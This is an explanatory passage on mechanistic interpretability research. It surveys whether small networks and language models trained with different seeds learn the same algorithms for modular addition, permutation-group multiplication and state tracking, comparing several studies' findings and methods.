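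Runs with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and runs with high rates mostly learned the Clock. The change was fairly sharp, and wider models needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to wider vectors increasing what the neurons and linear layers can do, while each attention weight remains a single number.

Some runs near the boundary had scores between those typical of the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these models could use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Even an ordinary Pizza model runs several copies of the algorithm, one per circle, and adds up their outputs.

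The map covers only models with clearly circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer models and between 6 and 12 per cent of the models with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody in the project worked out their algorithms. These models also answered every test question correctly, so neither Clock nor Pizza has been shown to describe a typical run.

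### What the seed changes and what the settings change

The points on the map differ in attention rate, and often in width, as well as in seed, so the map can't show how often retraining a run with the same settings but a new seed would change its algorithm. Other experiments show the seed's effect more clearly.

The seed determines which frequencies a model uses, and when $p$ is prime the choice is arbitrary. For example, when $p = 7$, we can rename every number by multiplying it by 2 modulo 7. The sums remain correct, and the circle with $k=2$ becomes the circle with $k=1$. The starting weights are drawn the same way for every number, so training favors no frequency over another. A frequency found in one run therefore doesn't help predict which frequencies the next run will use, just as a head's number in one run doesn't help predict its role in the next.

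Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer transformers with different seeds on addition modulo 53. The models differed in which frequencies they used and how many. Choosing frequencies at random would produce such differences. For example, 29 frequencies are available at $p=59$, so two runs that each picked five at random would share fewer than one on average, and two runs that each picked three would pick the same set once in 3,654 cases.

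Even at the same weight decay, the seed can determine which algorithm a model learns. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a very small constant-attention model on addition modulo 17, with 100 random sets of starting weights at each of four levels of weight decay. From the weakest weight decay to the strongest, the number embeddings formed circles in 0, 1, 12 and 18 of the 100 runs, and these models used the Pizza algorithm. In the other runs, the embeddings tended towards grids, often imperfect, in which sums with the same answer cluster together.

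In Muşat's runs, however, the circular models averaged between 60 and 77 per cent accuracy on new questions, and the others between 18 and 52 per cent. Each embedding had two numbers, enough for only one circle, so the seed may matter more here than in models that can combine several circles.

Zhong and colleagues predicted from their map that a wide enough model might learn the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. They tried a width of 1,024 and found one such run after several attempts. If the attempts differed only in their seeds, the seed determined which algorithm the model learned, but they do not report what the other attempts learned.

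The settings have more predictable effects. Joining the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them made non-circular solutions much more common in Zhong and colleagues' simpler networks. The modulus also matters, because when it is not prime, renaming the numbers can't turn every frequency into every other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained on addition modulo 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66.

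### The case for a single abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set called a coset, and only 10 is in both cosets.

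A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a group of numbers that are close together on one of the model's circles. In the earlier example with $p=7$, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 on the circle with $k=1$, and 1, 4 and 5 on the circle with $k=2$. Only the right answer, 1, is in both groups. The algorithm takes several random frequencies, narrows down the answer on each circle and combines the results.

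They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a model adds up Clock scores from $m$ random frequencies for a modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

Five frequencies are enough for $n=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, and nine are enough if the modulus is a hundred times larger. The formula leaves out the Pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't directly give the number a Pizza model needs.

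In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus for Clock, Pizza and simpler architectures. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every available frequency, but adding a layer or learned embeddings reduced this to a handful.

McCracken and colleagues then found that the input to almost every first-layer neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. In many networks, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without losing any accuracy. In later layers of transformers, they had to add waves in $a+b$ to the fit.

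This is good evidence that the networks have more in common than the names Clock and Pizza suggest. But the plan is so general that it gives little detail about how a given network carries it out. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the plan to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The plan rules out a network that memorised every question, but it fits networks that use three circles or eight, and networks that fail on different questions when a circle is missing.

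### Does the Clock occur at all?

Much of the same team then made a stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the networks labelled Clock and Pizza build nearly the same internal representation, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it does not arise in ordinary training.

Their argument starts from the waves in the first layer. If $\theta_a=2\pi ka/p$, a neuron's input is

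$$N(a,b)=\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),$$

where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the inputs of all the neurons with that frequency depend on only two quantities, $\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b$. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and they fill a disc. If the two shifts are independent, the inputs depend on four quantities, the separate coordinates of $a$ and $b$, which together form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the single circle that the Clock requires at this point.

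The proof's assumptions already exclude the Clock, because a sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ never contains the product that the Clock requires. The proof therefore can't rule out the Clock by itself, and the claim depends on how well these assumptions describe trained networks.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one model labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, the neurons' inputs formed a disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the inputs on which each neuron responded most strongly. With both ordinary and constant attention, these were mostly pairs in which $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle. The distributions of these inputs for the two designs were about 0.03 apart on a standard distance measure, while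 each was almost 0.2 from the distribution for networks that join the embeddings end to end.

The results on the original measures are less one-sided. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and answers. Ordinary and constant attention were 0.77 apart on this measure, a difference they themselves call very strong, and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. The two designs overlapped on both measures, so neither measure can classify every run, but the designs clearly differ on average. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded partly to $a+b$ directly, as expected under the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this to mean that attention does a small amount of multiplication.

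They also trained differently, on 90 per cent of the questions in small batches, while Zhong and colleagues used 80 per cent in a single batch and, it seems, much stronger weight decay. Clock-like models could be more common under those conditions, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined too few published models to settle this.

Among the 703 runs, those with ordinary attention all had the same settings, but their scores ranged widely between the Pizza extreme and the opposite one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to the frequencies a run happens to learn and to how much its neurons' two shifts differ. The seed seems to move a model along a scale between the two algorithms rather than select one of them.

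### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman looks for an "algorithmic core", a small set of directions in a layer's vectors that the task depends on. This approach doesn't require guessing the algorithm first.

1. Run the model on many inputs, and collect the layer's vectors, minus their average, in a table $H$ with one row per input.
2. For each input, calculate how much each output score would change if the vector changed slightly, and collect the results in a table $J$.
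3. Compute the singular value decomposition $HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, which ranks directions by how much they both vary and affect the output. The core consists of the directions spanned by $H^{\top}U_r$, where $U_r$ holds the first $r$ columns of $U$.
4. Keep only the core and check that the model still performs the task, then remove only the core and check that performance falls to about chance.

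Suppose the vectors vary a lot along one direction that doesn't affect the outputs, and moderately along a second that does. Changes along a third direction would also affect the outputs, but the vectors never vary along it. The core would contain only the second direction.

In the three runs on additions modulo 53, a core that passed both tests appeared at about the time the models began to answer new questions correctly. Schiffman then averaged the core's vectors for each answer and looked for a single matrix that turns the average for any answer $c$ into the average for $c+1$. In all three runs, this matrix was made up of rotations, as it would be if the numbers were arranged in circles. Each rotation's angle gives a frequency, and these frequencies differed between runs.

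This matrix can't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The two formulas differ only in a factor that depends on $a-b$, and averaging over all questions with the same answer removes that dependence. Agreement between the three runs therefore shows that each represents the answers on circles, but the runs could have computed those answers differently.

The number of frequencies also changed during training. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off soon after the models had solved the task, the cores stayed small. The proposed explanation is that a model can produce the same total score with smaller weights by spreading it over many frequencies. Two runs that use nearly all the frequencies must use nearly the same ones, so differences between seeds may be large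 when models first solve the task and shrink as training continues.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' conjecture that weight decay prunes the extra circles. The experiments differ in several ways, including Schiffman's use of dropout throughout. Dropout alone did not enlarge the cores, but Schiffman's comparison did not include weight decay without dropout.

### Cores beyond modular addition

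Schiffman also trained three one-layer transformers on sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol either repeats with probability 0.75 or moves to the next with probability 0.25. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8 per cent, close to the best possible, and removing it lowered accuracy to about 25 per cent, which is chance. In each run, the matrix that predicts the next step within the core had nearly the same eigenvalues as the rule that generated the sequences. Eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so researchers can compare them without aligning the models.

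The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average overlap of about 0.03. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.05, so the seed seems to determine the directions entirely.

Schiffman matched the cores by canonical correlation analysis to show that they hold the same information, and the average correlation was close to 1. That figure needs a baseline, because in a follow-up with 12 seeds, even random three-dimensional subspaces had first and second correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third correlation clearly separated the cores (0.95) from the random subspaces (0.16).

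The rest of the evidence comes from six released language models, from GPT-2 Small to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. When the models had to choose between singular and plural verbs, a single direction in a late layer of each model controlled the choice. Reversing the vectors along that direction made the models prefer the wrong verb almost every time. The positions of the test sentences along this direction had correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between pairs of models, including pairs from different families.

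Some of this agreement would occur in any models that can do the task, because the direction has to separate singular sentences from plural ones. The correlations stayed positive when Schiffman removed the effect of the nouns' grammatical number, which suggests that the models agree on more than whether a sentence is singular or plural.

On the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the other name, a core at the final token was enough to perform the task, but removing it barely reduced performance. Schiffman had to remove cores at two positions, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total, to bring performance near chance. A matrix fitted in one model to predict the first core's effect on the second explained 60 per cent of that effect in another model on average, compared with 77 per cent for a matrix fitted in that other model.

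These six models differ in design, size and, in most cases, training data, and each comes from a single run. Since such different models have similar cores, retrained copies of one model plausibly would too. But a core shows only where the information is in a layer's vectors, and different heads could have put it there in each run.

### The same algorithm at which level?

Whether two runs have learned the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The table illustrates this with three invented runs. Run 1 is a Pizza model with frequencies 4, 9 and 21, run 2 is a Pizza model with frequencies 2, 13 and 25, and run 3 is a Clock model with the same frequencies as run 1.

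| What a researcher compares | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all questions | same | same |
| McCracken and colleagues' abstract plan | same | same |
| Rotations from one answer to the next | same kind, different angles | same |
| Formula for the scores | same apart from the frequencies | different |
| Set of frequencies | different | same |

Zhong and colleagues find several algorithms and McCracken and colleagues find one, but these conclusions are compatible because the first group compares formulas and the second compares plans. Evidence can settle a narrower disagreement about how close networks with ordinary attention come to the Clock formula. The results on frequencies favour what Chughtai and colleagues call weak universality, because runs learn circuits from a common family but differ in the details.

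The right level of description depends on what a researcher wants to do. The abstract plan is enough to predict that a retrained model will probably contain waves of several frequencies. Researchers need the formula to predict which questions a damaged model will get wrong, because a Pizza model that loses some circles fails first on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the remaining circles. To remove a particular circle, they need its frequency, which they have to measure again in every run.

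Two runs can differ in all of these ways and still have the same attention patterns. In a constant-attention model, every head has the same fixed pattern, so Bali and colleagues' best-match score between any two runs would be a perfect 1.0, even if the runs shared no frequencies.

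## Group multiplication and state tracking

A network can learn addition modulo a prime using many equally good circles, so different seeds would be expected to learn different ones, as they do. Composing permutations is a harder test of whether solutions vary across seeds. The order of the inputs matters, and some solutions need many more neurons than others, so training could plausibly produce the same solution in every run.

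### Permutations as matrices

Three cards in slots 1, 2 and 3 can be rearranged in six ways: leave them alone, swap one of the three pairs, or move all three round in one of two directions. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six, and each can be undone. Mathematicians call a set with these properties a group, and this one $S_3$. The order of rearrangements in $S_3$ can change the result. Starting from A B C, swapping slots 1 and 2 and then slots 2 and 3 gives B C A, while the opposite order gives C A B. The numbers 0 to $p-1$ also form a group under addition modulo $p$, but there the order makes no difference.

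A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)=\rho(ab).$$

Here $ab$ means $a$ followed by $b$. One representation of $S_3$, the group of rearrangements of three cards, comes from matching each card to a corner of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two cards then reflects the triangle, moving all three rotates it by 120 degrees, and a 2×2 matrix describes each of these moves. This is the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations.

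The 120 permutations of five objects form the group $S_5$. Apart from the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every permutation, it has six irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

### Scoring answers with representations

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to read two group elements, $a$ and $b$, and name the result $ab$. They proposed that the networks convert $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiply them, and score each candidate answer $c$ by

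$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer the three matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. The table gives the scores for the six candidates in $S_3$.

| Candidate | How many | Standard score | Sign score | Sum | Cards in the right slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
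| Right answer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Differs from it by a swap | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Differs from it by a rotation | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Using both representations increases the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

The network they studied most closely learned multiplication in $S_5$. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention, and it trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible input pairs. Two of the six representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its output scores and nearly all of its input weights. Of the active neurons, 7 represented only sign and 119 represented only standard.

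Chughtai and colleagues then removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation. This raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Removing the parts that matched $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately made no difference. When they kept only the scores that the algorithm predicts, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

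The evidence is weakest for the multiplication itself. Only 11 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons matched $\rho(ab)$, and another 12 per cent matched none of the predicted terms. They worked out the multiplication neuron by neuron only for the sign representation, where four ReLU neurons are enough. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two signs, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_a+s_b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s_a-s_b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s_a-s_b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s_b-s_a)=2\,s_a s_b.$$

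For the 4×4 matrices, they inferred that the neurons multiply from the fact that the product was present.

### What each seed learned

Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each design. The table lists the representations used by the networks trained on permutations of five and six objects, in the order the networks learned them. "Standard-sign" is the standard representation multiplied by the sign, and 5d-a and 5d-b use 5×5 matrices, which differ between the two groups.

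| Seed | $S_5$, hidden-layer network | $S_5$, transformer | $S_6$, hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign | 5d-b, standard-sign, 5d-a, standard |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign | sign, standard, 5d-b |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b, standard |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard | sign, 5d-b, standard-sign, standard |

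All eight $S_5$ runs learned the sign representation first. It is easy to learn but cannot solve the task alone, because it only halves the number of possible answers. The runs then differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Of the four $S_6$ runs, one learned the standard representation second and the other three learned it last.

Of 50 more hidden-layer networks trained on $S_5$, most learned two representations, usually sign and standard. The standard-sign and 5×5 representations were less common, and no run learned the 6×6 one. All runs used the same training data, and each training step used all of it at once, so there was no data order to vary. The differences must therefore come from the starting weights.

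These results favour weak over strong universality. All the runs draw on the same short list of representations, which can be worked out in advance from the group, but the seed influences which ones each run uses. Analysing only the most closely studied network would have revealed just two of the six representations.

Some representations were much more common than others, so the choice is not arbitrary in the way that the choice of frequency is for a prime modulus. Matrix size did not reliably predict which representations networks learned, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to prefer smaller matrices. Some runs learned 5×5 matrices when 4×4 ones are enough to solve the task. The standard representation was also more common than the standard-sign one, even though the standard-sign matrices are the same size and give a lower loss for the same total weight norm.

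### An account based on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for $S_5$ and $S_6$ but concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices and that each neuron instead helps to rule out a set of answers.

The card that starts in slot 1 ends up in slot 3 exactly when the second shuffle fills slot 3 from the slot where the first shuffle put the card. A neuron can detect this match by giving the slots the values 2, 0 and −2 for the first shuffle and the opposite values for the second. The table shows the sum of the two values.

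| First shuffle sends the card to | Second fills slot 3 from slot 1 | From slot 2 | From slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Slot 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slot 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when the card ends in slot 3. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in those cases. When either neuron is active, the network can lower the scores of all answers that put this card in slot 3. Nine such checks, one for each card and slot, are enough to identify any of the six rearrangements.

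The rearrangements that leave the first card where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Those that send it to slot 2 form a coset of that subgroup, and those that send it to slot 3 form another. To test whether a neuron's input $f$ depends only on the coset, Stander and colleagues compared the variation within cosets with the total:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\bigl[f|_{gH}\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

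The sum runs over the cosets $gH$ of a subgroup $H$. A neuron that gives every member of a coset the same value scores 0, and one that ignores the cosets scores roughly the number of cosets. The study covered 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, and found each neuron's lowest score across all subgroups. Over 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, mostly below 0.000001. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and lowered it by one or two percentage points in the other two.

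They also changed the networks in ways that should matter only if this account is right. Reversing the signs of both inputs left accuracy at 100 per cent, because a zero stays zero. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent when they reversed only one. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron replace a mirrored pair, reduced the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

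We can't tell from the networks' scores which of the two accounts is right. In the earlier table of $S_3$ candidates, the last column counts the cards each candidate puts in the right slot, and subtracting 1 from each count gives exactly the standard scores. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching cards could therefore rank all the answers identically, with the same margins. Stander and colleagues make a similar argument about the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues reported.

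### Did the models differ, or only the explanations?

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions hold for the same neurons. In the triangle example, the corners are three vectors, and every matrix of the standard representation moves each corner onto a corner, possibly the same one. Suppose a neuron's input is the position of one corner along a fixed direction after the matrix has moved it. This input is a combination of matrix entries, as the first account requires, and it can take only three values, one for each corner, as the second requires. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the card example are, up to a scaling factor, the positions of the corners along a line parallel to one side of the triangle.

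Wu and colleagues write the contribution of a complete set of such neurons to the score of candidate $c$ as

$$-\sum_{v,\,v'\in V} v^{\top}\rho(c)\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[v^{\top}\rho(a)\,u-u^{\top}\rho(b)\,v'\bigr],$$

where $V$ is the set of corners and $u$ is the fixed direction. There is at least one neuron for every pair of corners. Each is silent when $ab$ moves corner $v'$ onto $v$, and also whenever the difference inside the ReLU is negative. When a neuron is active, it counts against the candidates that move $v'$ onto $v$. With the card values above, three of the nine neurons for $S_3$ are active on any question. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, those three always give the right answer a score of 4 and the best wrong answer a score of 1.

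This also explains why runs learn some representations more often than others. The smallest set of vectors that the standard matrices of $S_5$ move onto one another has 5 members, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The standard-sign representation needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that the smaller a representation's set, the more often Chughtai and colleagues' runs learned it. A network with 128 neurons has room for five standard circuits but only one standard-sign circuit. The four transformers had 512 neurons, and two of them learned standard-sign on $S_5$. This fits the explanation, but four runs are too few to test it.

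To check their explanation run by run, Wu and colleagues used it to prove how accurate each network is without trying every question:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in that network. The lead is the same for every question, so one question is enough.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could change that lead.
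4. Count the questions on which the lead is too large for the difference to overturn.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the real network's scores can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A poor explanation gives an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the proof fails.

All 100 networks trained on $S_5$ answered essentially every question correctly. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time needed to try every question. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from the formula, either because the direction $u$ varied between neurons or because some pairs of corners had no neuron. Networks with a varying direction tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior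 solution.

A proof based only on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues say some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions are weaker evidence for the coset account than they first appear.

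The first two studies disagreed about interpretation. The same networks have both properties, and each study described part of the mechanism. Runs with different seeds do differ, however, in which representations they use and in whether they build the full circuit or an incomplete or uneven one. The short list of representations covers what a run can contain, but it no longer seems to describe the full range of circuits, since about half the runs do something that nobody has fully explained.

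### Two ways to track a sequence of shuffles

All these networks combine only two permutations. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to read sequences of 100 permutations, from either $S_3$ or $S_5$, and give the arrangement after each one. In most experiments, they fine-tuned the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on 900,000 such sequences.

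A model could follow the shuffles one at a time, but with one layer per shuffle it would need about 100 layers. Li and colleagues found no sign of this. Instead, each trained model used one of two mechanisms:

- The associative mechanism merges neighbouring shuffles. One layer combines pairs, the next combines pairs of pairs, and so on, so the stretch that each position covers doubles with every layer. Seven doublings cover 128 shuffles.
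- The parity-associative mechanism first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which needs only a few early layers. This halves the possible answers, from six to three in $S_3$ and from 120 to 60 in $S_5$. The model then finds the rest of the answer by merging, as in the associative mechanism.

Both kinds of model learned the training task, so telling them apart took several tests. One was activation patching. Li and colleagues ran a model on a sequence $x'$ that differed from an original sequence $x$ only in its first permutation. Then they overwrote the internal vectors at the start of $x'$, in one layer, with those from $x$. They measured how far this moved the model back towards the original answer:

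$$\mathrm{NLD}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}(x'_{\text{patched}})-\mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x)-\mathrm{LD}(x')}.$$

LD is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. If LD is 8 for the original sequence, −8 for the altered one and 0 after patching, the result is 0.5, meaning that patching restored half of the difference. In a parity-associative model, the parity had reached the final position by about layers 3 to 5. Patching the earlier positions in later layers could restore other parts of the answer but not its parity.

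The table compares this result with three other tests, one of which trains a probe, or small classifier, to read the parity.

| Test | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Patching early positions in middle layers | parity and the rest of the answer behave alike | the answer keeps the wrong parity |
| Probe for parity | succeeds only in the last layer, or nowhere | succeeds in early layers |
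| Sequence length at which accuracy drops below 98 per cent | same for parity and for the full answer | longer for parity than for the full answer |
| Heads that attend to odd permutations | none | at least two in the first few layers |

The last row describes a head role that appears in some runs but not others. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. In a parity-associative model of $S_3$, the two highest scores were 90 and 86 per cent. No head in the associative model scored above about 3 per cent.

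They caution that these signatures are necessary for each mechanism but not sufficient, so the models could still be using a more complicated mechanism. Patching and probing always placed each model in the same group, which makes the division into groups more convincing.

Associative models usually stayed accurate on sequences longer than those in training, and they tended to reach a lower loss sooner than parity-associative models. Runs with the same mechanism also differed in detail. In the parity-associative models of $S_3$ that were examined, the vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even arrangements on one face and the odd ones on the other. Which even arrangement sat opposite which odd one varied between models.

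### Does the seed alone decide?

Models trained to track state can learn either an associative or a parity-associative mechanism. Changing only the order of the training data could switch the mechanism that the same pretrained model learned. GPT-2 models learned the two about equally often, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism when pretrained and the parity-associative one when trained from scratch. Model size made little difference. The seed can therefore have much more influence on the mechanism in one architecture than in another.

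For these counts, Li and colleagues sorted models after 10,000 training steps by how accuracy changed with sequence length, and did not repeat every test on each run. Sorting at this point is reasonable because the mechanisms separate early in training. Parity-associative models learn the parity over the full 100-step sequence before they learn the full answer, while associative models learn both together.

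Earlier training can also determine which mechanism a model learns. Models first trained to predict only the parity later learned the parity-associative mechanism. Models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, where the topic made some permutations more common than others, always learned the associative one. First training on documents of uniformly random permutations did not change the proportion of models that learned each mechanism. Training first on short sequences led to either mechanism, with two of five GPT-2 runs becoming associative and three parity-associative.

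### From exact tasks to language models

Experiments on small networks can disprove strong universality as a general rule, but they cannot show how often language models will differ across seeds, because that depends on which solutions are available and the resources each requires. The results on $S_5$ suggest that resource requirements matter, since runs most often learned the representations whose circuits need the fewest neurons. If one solution to a language task requires far fewer resources than the others, as may be true of attending to the previous token, runs with different seeds might learn it far more consistently than they learn the same frequencies in modular addition.

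The state-tracking experiments used models closer to ordinary language models, because most had been trained on real text before they were trained on permutations. Mathematicians have proved that many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as tracking permutations of five objects, but this doesn't show that models solve them that way. Li and colleagues leave open whether their models use the same mechanisms for other tasks, including following a situation described in a story.

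Researchers studying exact tasks can list every input and know the correct rule, which they can't do with language. In group multiplication, they can also write down the possible representations beforehand. Even so, two teams explained the same small networks differently, and a third could certify its own explanation for only about half of its runs. An explanation of a language-model circuit based on one run and a few interventions therefore deserves less confidence than any of these.

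Chughtai and colleagues proposed looking in each of the MultiBERTs for the circuit, traced earlier in GPT-2 small, that completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name. The PolyPythias, released later, would suit this test better because they predict the next token, as GPT-2 does.
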